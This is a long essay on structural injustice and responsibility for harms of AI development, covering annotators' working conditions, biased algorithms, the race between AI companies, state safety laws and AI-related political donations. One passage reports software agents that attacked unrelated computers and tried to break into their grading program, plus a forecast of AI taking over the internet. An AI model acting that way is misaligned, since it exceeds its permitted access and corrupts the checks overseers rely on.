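It isn't clear that the refusal view requires even that. People accept some risk to others for convenience. Barry and Cullity use the example of driving, and estimate that 50 years of driving by an average American takes about 80 hours of life from pedestrians under 20. If a catastrophe would take 40 years from each of eight billion people, raising its probability by about one in 35 trillion would do the same expected harm as that driving. Nobody can tell whether a subscription adds more or less than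 that, so the subscriber can't use the comparison to show that his risk is either trivial or excessive.

The subscriber may have a better reason to cancel, which is to show others that he takes the harm seriously. John and colleagues think that people who contribute to a harm should do this, partly because it can be a first step towards acting together. If he tells his friends why he cancelled, he may help to create the kind of norm Alexander describes, whereas cancelling quietly would do little more than end his own contribution.

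The citizen has much less to refuse. She can sell her AI shares if her pension scheme lets her choose another fund, and if she believes that faster AI development could end in catastrophe, she should not treat a candidate's promise to speed it up as a reason to vote for him. But she can't opt out of the laws and markets in which AI companies operate, so she could not follow a rule that forbade her to support them in any way. If she has any further responsibility, it must be to help change those laws and markets, and the refusal view offers no guidance on how to do that.

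## Is AI development a structural harm?

If laws and markets are part of what makes AI development harmful, citizens have a reason to help change them. If the harm comes from decisions that a few companies are free to change, holding those companies to account might be enough. The answer may differ for the harm that AI already does and the catastrophe that some people fear.

### Harm that AI does already

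Before a company can train an AI model, people called annotators often have to prepare the data, for instance by labelling what is in a picture. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) describes their working conditions, relying on *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 book by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant based on years of field research. Many annotators in East Africa and South-East Asia have very short contracts, work extremely long hours under constant surveillance, and earn barely enough to live on, or less. Some are children. Because the work needs little equipment, workers almost anywhere in the world can replace them.

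Buddeberg finds these conditions strikingly similar to those in the sweatshops Young wrote about. One difference is that few chatbot users know annotators exist, and Buddeberg says AI companies deliberately keep users unaware of them. Field research is good evidence that such conditions exist but a poor guide to how common they are. The industry has also changed since 2024. Companies now generate more of their training data artificially, though Buddeberg expects they will still need people to test and correct it.

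Some of the miners who dig the metals for computer chips work in dangerous conditions, but the same metals go into phones and cars, so it is hard to say how much of the harm is due to AI. Data centres use a great deal of water and energy, which Buddeberg counts as a further source of injustice.

Some AI systems treat groups of people unfairly. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim discuss an algorithm that hospitals used to choose the patients with the greatest medical needs for extra care. Its developers used the predicted cost of each patient's treatment as a measure of need. The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients, but the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. In 2019, researchers found that it selected far fewer of them than it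 should have.

This could happen without anyone involved being racist. Himmelreich and Lim suggest that the difference in spending comes partly from doctors' assumptions about Black patients, partly from the distance to medical care, and partly from Black Americans' lower trust in the medical system. The bias is about as well established as any harm from AI, but it came from a single-purpose algorithm that predates today's chatbots. The engineer contributes to this kind of harm only if hospitals, employers or courts use her company's models for similar decisions.

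Job losses are less certain. Buddeberg writes that AI risks causing massive job losses. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists serious economic disruption among the dangers of AI, although he runs Anthropic, one of the companies developing it. Both are warning about the future more than reporting what has happened. If the losses come, AI companies will have contributed, but so will employers who replace their staff and customers who prefer a cheaper service.

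### The risk of a catastrophe

In the summer of 2026, a group of software agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them, all without being asked. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the incident, citing an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In his essay, Amodei argues that a similar group with slightly greater abilities could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks and biological terrorism.

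The incident is good evidence that current AI agents can do harm their makers did not intend. Any claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is a forecast, and people who know the same facts disagree about it. Donald Trump has called the fear of AI a hoax. The companies that build the most powerful models contribute most directly to whatever risk there is, which may extend to everyone alive. Investors, chipmakers and paying customers help them.

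Young's definition of injustice requires that some people gain while others face a threat. AI development can meet this definition even if it endangers everyone, because the gains from taking that risk are shared very unequally. The engineer is highly paid, while a farmer who has never used a chatbot faces the same added danger and has so far gained very little.

### What philosophers mean by the structure

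In *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, Lin and Chen (2022) define a social structure as background conditions that arise from norms, shared meanings and the distribution of resources. They think AI bias exists when an AI system and its surroundings together make an existing inequality worse, and that it is a mistake to look for bias only inside an algorithm.

Structural harm from AI can begin before anyone writes any code. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which mostly affects Black people and is about as severe. Developers are more likely to work on a disease if there is money and data for it. Once a system is finished, a rich hospital may use it to assist its doctors, while a poor one may have to rely on it even when it performs badly. An algorithm that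 was equally accurate for every group would not correct either inequality.

Lin and Chen think liability is a poor fit for harms from AI because it requires control and knowledge, and both conditions are hard to meet. So many people and technologies go into an AI system that perhaps nobody had much control, and even the engineers who built it may be unable to explain what it does. Lin and Chen therefore assign political responsibility to nearly everyone who takes part, from chief executives and engineers to governments and ordinary users. Like Young in her later work, they think people can fulfill this responsibility only through collective action.

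Himmelreich and Lim use Young's account of structure, which includes physical things such as roads and buildings as well as rules and habits. They leave open whether AI operates within this structure or has become part of it, as the tax system and the courts are. If AI has become part of it, the engineer is in a different position from Sandy or a shopper, because the engineer helps build the structure other people have to live in. Himmelreich and Lim hold that every person and organisation has some responsibility to address structural injustice in future, even if nobody can hold them responsible for its existence.

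The political theorist Jude Browne proposes a stricter test in *The Untraceability of Structural Injustice* (2024), defining structural injustice as injustice that we cannot trace to anyone's fault. Her book *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance* applies this to AI. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Ground Truth* (2025) describes the European Union's AI Act as an attempt to find or deter those directly responsible for harm. Browne considers such laws vital, but thinks they leave out AI's effects on society that are nobody's fault. She makes a similar complaint about the British government's "pro-innovation" approach. In *Putting the Public into the Public Body* (2025), she recommends asking whose interests are at play, and the book discusses public bodies with lay members as one place to do this.

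Buddeberg combines Young's ideas with those of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that all people share a responsibility to discover common problems and solve them by argument. She does not formally define structure, but points to a handful of very rich companies, their investors and an economic order that she traces to colonialism. She argues that annotators should organise across borders and that citizens should press for stricter regulation and higher taxes on AI companies. She doubts that this will succeed soon, since the same companies control much of public debate through social media, but she thinks the duty to oppose injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

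The four accounts assign responsibility very widely, and their best examples are biased decisions and badly paid work. Much of the harm in those cases comes from many people's ordinary conduct and from inequalities older than AI. Buddeberg also mentions military AI and other physical dangers, but responsibility for a catastrophe needs a separate argument, because only a few companies could cause one.

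### Competition between AI companies

That argument starts from the pressure the companies put on each other. Amodei writes that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers an example. The policy sets out safeguards that the company must add as its models become more capable, and it used to include a promise to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

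Seven months later, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. The two decisions are consistent if a pause by one company achieves little. Its customers and investors would move to its rivals, which would keep taking the same risks, and the most cautious company would have less influence over them. It would be much like Wolff's producer, who goes out of business because he pays more than the going wage.

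Amodei's proposals also suggest that one company can do only a limited amount alone. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic will take the first step alone by giving independent evaluators the same access to its systems as its employees have. The second step is for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to progress, and the third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The second step would need an exemption from antitrust law, which normally stops competitors from agreeing to slow down. Antitrust law was not intended to make AI dangerous, but it makes such an agreement harder, and Young thinks structures usually do harm in this unintended way. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees, likewise refers to "intense competitive pressure" on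 companies and countries not to slow down alone.

The New Indian Express explains the race with a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players each decide whether to pause. Their choices depend on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much it would cost to lose control of AI, and how sure they are that there is anything to win. The model has four outcomes:

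- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage of it.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the other hurries to catch up.

The case for calling the risk structural is strongest if the companies are in Trust, where each adds to a danger it would rather avoid and neither can safely stop alone. But if a company would keep racing even with a guarantee that its rivals had stopped, its ambition would explain more of the danger than competition does. The February change is consistent with both explanations, because a company that wanted to race anyway would also want to drop its promise.

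### A few companies that know the risks

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, has been profitable for two consecutive quarters and is preparing to go public. A company in the lead has more room to slow down than one struggling to survive. Karpf does not trust the companies to police themselves and wants regulation to change their incentives.

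The number of companies matters too. In Wolff's example of smoke from household fires, no single household makes much difference. But Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress at the frontier. If he is right, investigators could easily trace a disaster to the company whose model caused it.

In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei himself stresses how much the risk depends on the companies' choices, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The chance that criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon, he argues, depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. The chance of losing control of the model depends on how carefully the developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and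 whether they are willing or required to hold it back.

Lin and Chen's two conditions for liability are therefore much easier to meet here than in the case of bias. The companies control whether they release a model, and they have published warnings about what might go wrong. Their engineers can't fully explain how the models work, but we can still blame the companies for releasing them, just as we blame a drunk driver for driving when he doesn't know whether he will hit anyone. Competition is not much of an excuse either. A haulage company that makes its drivers go without sleep because its rivals do is still liable when a lorry crashes.

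This shows that the companies can be liable, but the harm could still be structural. If a court closed one AI company for recklessness, its engineers and investors could move to another, which would compete under the same rules. Young made the same point about guilty sweatshop managers. Liability may also be hard to enforce. Buddeberg notes that the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A large enough catastrophe might also destroy the courts that would hear the case.

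### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

Maeve McKeown (2024), in *Pure, Avoidable, and Deliberate Structural Injustice*, offers a way to keep both ideas. She thinks Young paid too little attention to power. A structure rewards some choices and penalises others, but it does not force anyone to make a particular choice, and powerful people and organisations have more options than others. Landlords, for instance, gain from high rents but could charge less. McKeown divides structural injustice into three kinds.

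| Kind | What makes it so | McKeown's example |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Nobody intends or could foresee the injustice, and nobody has the capacity to remedy it | Perhaps climate change |
| Avoidable | People could foresee the injustice, and some have the capacity to remedy it but fail to | Sandy's housing |
| Deliberate | Powerful agents benefit from the injustice and keep it going on purpose | Sweatshops |

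McKeown argues that garment companies keep sweatshops going by lobbying, setting their own weak standards and manipulating consumers. She says a company can be to blame for trying to perpetuate an injustice even if the attempt fails, in answer to the objection that the result can't be deliberate because no company controls how a whole market turns out. She therefore goes further than Young and holds people morally responsible if they could relieve an injustice and don't, or if they deliberately maintain it.

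She doubts that pure cases exist. Even climate change fits her definition poorly, because scientists have predicted it for decades. She still considers it a possible case because stopping it may require everyone to build a new economic system together.

If Buddeberg is right that AI companies hide data annotators from the public, the harm to annotators looks deliberate, because the companies profit from bad working conditions and help conceal them. The harm from the hospital algorithm changed category over time. Its developers apparently did not foresee the bias, but any hospital that kept using it after the 2019 study could have known about it. Browne also describes injustices that begin as structural and later become somebody's fault, and she criticises Young for not allowing for this change.

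On McKeown's account, an AI catastrophe would be an avoidable harm if someone has the capacity to prevent it. Perhaps no single company does, but the American and Chinese governments together might. According to Alberto, Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Much of the blame would then fall on governments. The harm would not be pure, because the companies have foreseen it, or deliberate, because they don't want it to happen. But if a company lobbied against safety laws in order to keep racing, the harm would be closer to deliberate, even though the company didn't want a disaster.

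If investigators could trace an AI disaster to one company's reckless release of a model, the disaster would not meet Browne's definition of structural injustice, though the incentives behind the release might. McKeown would call the disaster structural and also blame the company. McKeown's description is more useful for deciding what the engineer owes, because it allows her to share responsibility for the AI race while her managers bear more of the blame for how they run it.

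### If AI does more good than harm

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, slower AI development will mean more deaths, and someone who speeds it up may have little or nothing to offset.

Suppose the engineer's work adds eight expected deaths from a catastrophe, as in the earlier example, but also brings forward a cure for a disease that kills one person a minute. If the cure arrives eight minutes sooner because of her, she prevents eight deaths, and her net expected harm is zero before she donates anything. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if everyone died. Nobody can measure the eight minutes or the eight deaths, so she can easily believe whichever figures suit her.

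Amodei's view supports the engineer less than it may seem to. He thinks AI can do enormous good, but also that it is now advancing too fast. AI would exist without the engineer, so she mostly affects how soon more powerful models arrive and how safe they are. Because her work speeds up AI development, it could do net harm even if AI development as a whole does more good than harm. Amodei's company also stands to profit if people believe his forecast of cures.

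Himmelreich and Lim doubt that adding up harms and benefits can settle such questions. They use a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which Jones has an accident in the transmission room of a television station. His colleagues can spare him an hour of excruciating pain only by interrupting a football match that millions of people are watching. Intuitively, they should interrupt the match, but a sum of pleasures and pains might favour the viewers if there were enough of them. Similarly, the convenience of a chatbot to millions of users doesn't justify underpaying the people who labelled its data. The case is less persuasive when the benefits are medical, since a cure for a fatal disease matters far more to a patient than a football match does to a viewer.

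Himmelreich and Lim also imagine an employer who secretly uses AI to track what workers eat and how much they exercise, and then serves them healthier lunches. The workers benefit, but they never agreed to be tracked. People who expect to gain from AI on balance could similarly object that companies are exposing them to a catastrophic risk without their consent.

### Which position each description favours

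Young's position is strongest if the companies would rather slow down but competition prevents them. In that case, the engineer's donation would not change the race, and neither would her resignation if the company replaced her. Fixing this would take an agreement or a law, which people have to bring about together. The subscriber and the citizen would share this responsibility even if their own contributions made no measurable difference.

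The view that an engineer can cancel her contribution to a risk by donating doesn't depend on whether the risk is structural, as long as her work and her donation affect the same risk. If AI and her own work both do more good than harm, she has no net harm to cancel, though the annotators could still have a claim against her company.

The annotators' claim falls under the compensation view, which is strongest where the injustice is deliberate and the victims are people we can find. The companies would owe the annotators most. Under the same view, the patients whom the hospital algorithm passed over have a claim against the hospitals that kept using it, but probably not against her.

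Refusal makes most sense if a few companies are knowingly risking other people's lives when they could reasonably stop. The engineer would then be helping particular people do something reckless, and their rivals' equal recklessness would excuse neither her nor them.

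## Can donations change a structure?

An agreement or law to slow the race between AI companies would need researchers to draft it and campaigners to win support for it, and somebody has to pay them. The third step of the structural argument holds that a donation relieves some effects of an injustice but doesn't change the processes that cause it. Paying a campaigner may be a way to change those processes, which is a difficulty for that step.

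### Relief, research and reform

The engineer could give her $40,000 to data annotators who can't pay their rent. She could pay researchers to develop better tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Or she could fund a campaign for a law that makes companies run such tests.

The structural argument applies fully to the gift to the annotators. The gift lets them keep their homes, but the company offers them the same contracts the next month.

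It is harder to say whether funding research changes a structure. A better test changes little if companies can ignore the results, and a company that can test its models more cheaply may release them sooner. But a law sometimes depends on earlier research. In 2026, Illinois legislators considering SB 315, a bill requiring the largest AI companies to hire outside auditors, had to find out whether anyone could do the audits. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, was comfortable keeping the requirement because small specialist firms and large accounting firms already had the skills. A donor who had helped fund the development of auditing methods would have made that requirement a little easier to defend.

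If the engineer funds a campaign for a law and the campaign wins, the third step is false of her gift. If the campaign loses, the structure stays as it was, but the volunteers' work didn't change it either. Corvino and Pirni think that people who campaign and lose have still done what Young asks, so defeat alone can't show that a donor has done the wrong kind of thing. Money can also shift power without a new law. The engineer could pay the salary of a union organiser chosen by the annotators, and the annotators would decide what to demand.

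Young's requirement that people join with others still applies to gifts of this kind. Beck thinks that someone who knowingly funds a campaign has joined it. If he is right, the engineer's donation counts towards her political responsibility, but it may not fulfil all of it, since she could also organise her colleagues. A retired investor with plenty of money but no industry contacts might fulfil nearly all of his responsibility by donating.

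### The institutional critique and the reply

Many critics of effective altruism say it neglects institutions. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), the philosopher Iason Gabriel examined the charges that the movement is insensitive to justice, that its methods are biased, and that it is poorly placed to achieve systemic change. The last two charges are connected. Researchers can give mosquito nets to some villages and not others, then count the deaths in each. They can rarely test a campaign for a national law this way, so a donor who insists on strong evidence will tend to fund relief even where reform would do more good.

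Berkey replies that nothing in effective altruism rules out paying for reform. If reform does the most good, effective altruists should fund it. If it doesn't, critics have to explain why donors should choose it when the same money could do more good elsewhere.

Suppose a $4 million campaign raises the chance of passing a safety law by 5 percentage points, and the law would prevent 20,000 deaths. The campaign then prevents 1,000 expected deaths. If every dollar contributes equally, the engineer's $40,000 prevents 10 of them, about as many as it would at a malaria charity. If the campaign raises the chance by only half a point, her donation prevents one. Political scientists could not reliably tell her which figure is right. Berkey's reply therefore successfully defends the principle, but the worry about method remains because donors may still avoid reform whenever its effects are this uncertain.

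A defender of Young can also answer the second half of the reply by arguing that taking part in an unjust structure might give someone a duty to help reform it, even if her money would do more good elsewhere. The drawback is that the engineer would sometimes have to fund a campaign with money that could have saved children from malaria. But this answer explains why the structural argument differs from the advice to do the most good.

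### Charities, advocacy groups and political committees

American tax and election law treats these gifts differently, and much of the giving that changes laws is not legally charitable. The numbers in the table refer to sections of the tax code. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates.

| | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Advocacy group, 501(c)(4) | Super PAC |
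|---|---|---|---|
| Can donors deduct the gift from taxable income? | Yes | Generally no | No |
| Can it lobby for a bill? | Within limits | Without limit | Elections are its main business |
| Can it back candidates? | No | Yes, if this is not its main activity | Yes, without limit |
| Must it name its donors publicly? | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |

A charity can therefore pay for research on whether audits make AI safer, but it can spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying for a law that requires them. If the engineer's marginal tax rate is about a third, giving $40,000 to the charity costs her about $27,000, while giving it to an advocacy group costs her the full $40,000. The tax system favours gifts for relief and research over those most likely to change a structure.

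Political donors often use several kinds of organization at once. Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation of AI, has a main super PAC and a separate affiliate for each party. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), it also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which can run issue advertisements without disclosing who paid for them. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has similar committees and an advocacy group, Public First Action.

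### Three state laws

In 2025 and 2026, three American states passed laws on the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. All three require the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to follow it.

California's law was already a compromise. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says that legislators changed it significantly at the request of wealthy AI developers. New York's bill was stronger. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explains that the bill would have stopped a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Trade groups such as NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New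 York lobbying on bills of this kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. That is less than the total of eight gifts the size of the engineer's. The American Prospect reports that text messages urged New Yorkers to oppose the RAISE Act, and that the investor Ron Conway gave money to both Governor Kathy Hochul's campaign and Leading the Future. On the other side, the advocacy group Encode supported the bill, and the Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether organised a letter to Hochul from more than 150 parents.

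New York's procedure helped the bill's opponents. A governor can wait until the end of the year to sign a bill and negotiate amendments whose details the state doesn't disclose. San Francisco Public Press says this gave the industry time to lobby both before and after Governor Hochul signed. Her proposal replaced the original text with a near copy of California's law, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won back a few stronger terms. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the amended law's requirements, which include protecting unreleased models from theft and assessing the risks of using them internally.

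The industry's money may have led to the rewrite, since the money and the weaker text arrived together. But the timing would look the same if Hochul already agreed with the companies. She may have wanted New York's rules to match California's anyway, and President Trump was planning an executive order against state AI laws at the time.

The final Illinois bill went further than the laws it was modeled on. New York requires one independent audit when a company becomes large enough to be covered, while Illinois requires one every year. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, but TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, and the American Innovators Network objected to the audits. The network's director said in Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) that the audits would be too expensive for startups. This objection is weak because the requirement covers only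 companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Secure AI, a nonprofit that seeks AI regulation, helped shape the bill. Legislators later amended it to address concerns from Secure AI, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency, specifying who could act as an auditor and how to protect companies' secrets. They also delayed the law's start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens can't sue under it. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate 52 to 5.

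Someone who gave to Secure AI before the law changed could reasonably claim to have helped pay for the change. She couldn't say how much her donation contributed, because two leading AI companies supported the bill and only five legislators opposed it, so it might have passed without her. Anyone who campaigned for the bill unpaid would face the same uncertainty.

The law may not change the structure that makes AI development dangerous. A company can write a weak safety plan, follow it and pass its audit, as Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, points out in NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He wants outside evaluators to help judge whether a model is ready for release. But the law does remove one competitive disadvantage of being careful, because every large developer has to pay for audits. Illinois lawmakers estimate that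 the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, which few developers would want to leave. If the companies would rather slow down but can't rely on each other to do the same, they need rules that bind all of them. Laws like this one are a small example, and a limit on how fast companies could release models would go much further.

### The elections of November 2026

Donors on both sides then tried to influence who would write the next laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White, which shows that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a higher total, with more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future, which also spent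 on a race for governor.

In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records shortly before polling day and found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. About two-fifths of it went to the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

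Defeating one legislator can still be worth $8 million to an industry if the defeat frightens others. White thinks much of the influence of crypto super PACs, the model for Leading the Future, comes from this fear. In this case, the attack also helped the other side raise money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the $80 million came in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary. The organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's spending.

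The results in November look very different depending on how we count them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future has the better record, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can distort a success rate. The crypto industry's Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. In the largest of these, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican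 candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the elections a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Some of its candidates may matter a good deal, including Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write state AI laws in California and Colorado. But public opinion probably did more than Public First's money. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links anger about data centres to the Democrats' capture of Congress. A group that backs regulation in such a year will have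 winning candidates whether or not its advertisements changed any votes.

Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee that they will support the donor's policy either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

The two networks also face different tasks. A new federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes. Opponents need to stop it at only one of these points. A dollar may therefore have more effect when spent on preventing reform than on achieving it, which would put the engineer's campaign gift at a disadvantage. But once a law has passed, the same obstacles make it hard to repeal.

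### The power of donors

If the engineer's $40,000 gift does help to pass a law, she has had more influence over it than a cleaner at her company, who also has one vote but cannot afford such a gift. Young's account of injustice includes some people having power over others, so a donor who reforms a structure by outspending her fellow citizens seems to rely on the sort of inequality she should be working against.

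In *Politics and Foreign Donations*, Bengtson and Timmer (2026) approach this problem by asking whether foreign money in politics is wrong in some special way. They start from a Dutch billionaire who gave to political parties in both the Netherlands and Germany, and split his case into two hypothetical donors. Bob gives a large sum to a candidate in his own country, and Betsy gives the same amount to a candidate in a neighbouring country. Many people would object more strongly to Betsy's donation.

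One possible reason is that German elections are none of her business. The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a law would affect should have a vote on it. But laws affect people across borders, and an American trade decision can matter more to some Latin Americans than to many people in the United States. Betsy may therefore have as much at stake in Germany as Bob has at home. Another principle gives a vote only to people who are subject to the law. On one reading, this would let Bavarian sausage-makers vote on the rules for making sausages but exclude the people a bad sausage might poison.

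Bengtson and Timmer also consider taking existing borders and voting rights as given. Betsy, the foreign donor, then has a say where she should have none, while Bob, the domestic donor, has more say than he should. They reply that both have one vote too many. They find nothing distinctively wrong with foreign donations, and conclude that anyone who opposes large foreign donations should oppose large domestic ones equally.

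Their argument is uncomfortable for American donors to AI campaigns. United States law bars foreigners from giving to candidates, so an annotator in Kenya can't support a candidate who promises to protect her. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, could each legally give $25 million to Leading the Future, although the laws they hope to shape will affect her too. The same objection applies to the large donors to Public First, even if their cause is better.

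Public First could say that it is only cancelling out the industry's money. This is a reasonable defence of matching an opponent's spending, but Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him. To justify the difference, it would have to argue that its spending must also make up for companies' other advantages, such as lobbyists and easy access to officials.

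Bengtson and Timmer discuss a view on which democracy is valuable because it tends to produce good laws, and a large donation does damage by pushing the process towards what the donor wants. They note that the damage grows with the donation's impact. The objection is therefore strongest against the donations that change structures most, which are also the best counterexamples to the claim that donations leave structures in place. Someone who raises it accepts that money can change a structure but objects to donors deciding how.

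The objection is much weaker against small gifts. If 100,000 subscribers each gave $240 to a campaign, it would have $24 million, and no single donor could tell it what to demand. That would come close to the collective action Young has in mind. The engineer's $40,000 falls in between. It is tiny beside Andreessen's $25 million, but it could pay much of a junior campaigner's salary, and a small nonprofit might listen carefully to someone who gives that much every year. She could reduce the problem by giving without conditions to a group whose members choose its policies, such as a union of annotators. Bengtson and Timmer's examples also concern money for parties and candidates. A research grant gives the donor less power because legislators can ignore the results, though it will usually change less too.

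### Money from AI companies

Much of the money for promoting AI regulation comes from people who build AI. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, up to a quarter of what the group had raised by the end of June, and another $20 million in July. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) says the group can't use the company's gifts to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction has limited effect, because money for public education can free other donors' money for elections.

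Anthropic wants governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. These rules would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors. A company has good reason to pay for a campaign for such rules if it would like to be more careful but fears falling behind its competitors, or if it can meet the rules more cheaply than they can. Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back its competitors in China.

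A group may avoid demands that its largest donor would dislike. Public First Action might campaign for audits that Anthropic supports but stay quiet about a law that would close the company's most profitable business. NDTV Profit describes both political networks as unabashed promoters of AI that depend largely on technology money. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's position, because the founders of Public First may have wanted the same rules before Anthropic donated. A better test would be whether the group ever campaigns for a law that Anthropic opposes.

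Donors can create this dependence without putting any pressure on the group. If they hold much of their wealth in AI shares, a law that made AI companies less valuable would also reduce what they could give. The engineer's donations also depend on the industry. A group with many supporters like her would lose income if it persuaded AI companies to shrink, so it might find reasons to ask for something milder. Small subscriptions from members outside the industry would make it less vulnerable.

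Employees may also have some influence over where AI fortunes go. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave Leading the Future $25 million earlier in 2026 and planned to give another $25 million. NDTV Profit reported that after Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out. If their protests were the reason, they kept $25 million from Leading the Future, as much as the engineer would give away in 625 years.

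## What one person's political action achieves, and whether giving displaces it

The OpenAI employees who objected to Brockman's gift may have changed his mind, but the outcome would almost certainly have been the same if one engineer among them had kept quiet. Young asks people to act together because nobody can change a structure alone, which also makes it hard to see what any one person adds. A critic who tells the engineer that donating $40,000 will never change the AI industry therefore has to explain why her evenings of campaigning would change it.

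### The chance of being decisive

One way to assess a person's political action is to count its expected effects, as Broome does for emissions. Nye, Youngman and Williams call this the expected consequences approach in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (2024). They put the chance that a voter in an arbitrary state decides a US general election at about 1 in 60 million.

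Suppose the better candidate's policies would be worth $100 to each of 330 million Americans, or $33 billion in all. A vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election would then have an expected value of $550. If voting takes a citizen an hour, she could do little else in that time that would help people as much.

The $100 figure is invented, and the result depends on it. The calculation also assumes that the citizen knows which candidate is better. If she is only 60 percent sure, and the wrong candidate would do as much damage as the right one would do good, her vote is worth a fifth as much, or $110.

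She can compare a vote with a donation in the same way. Suppose one candidate's AI policy would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, the policy would prevent 800,000 deaths in expectation, and her vote would prevent one seventy-fifth of a death. She would have to give between $40 and $67 to do as much good at the prices Stefánsson quotes for malaria charity. But nobody can say whether the policy would lower the risk by one in 10,000, by a tenth of that, or not at all.

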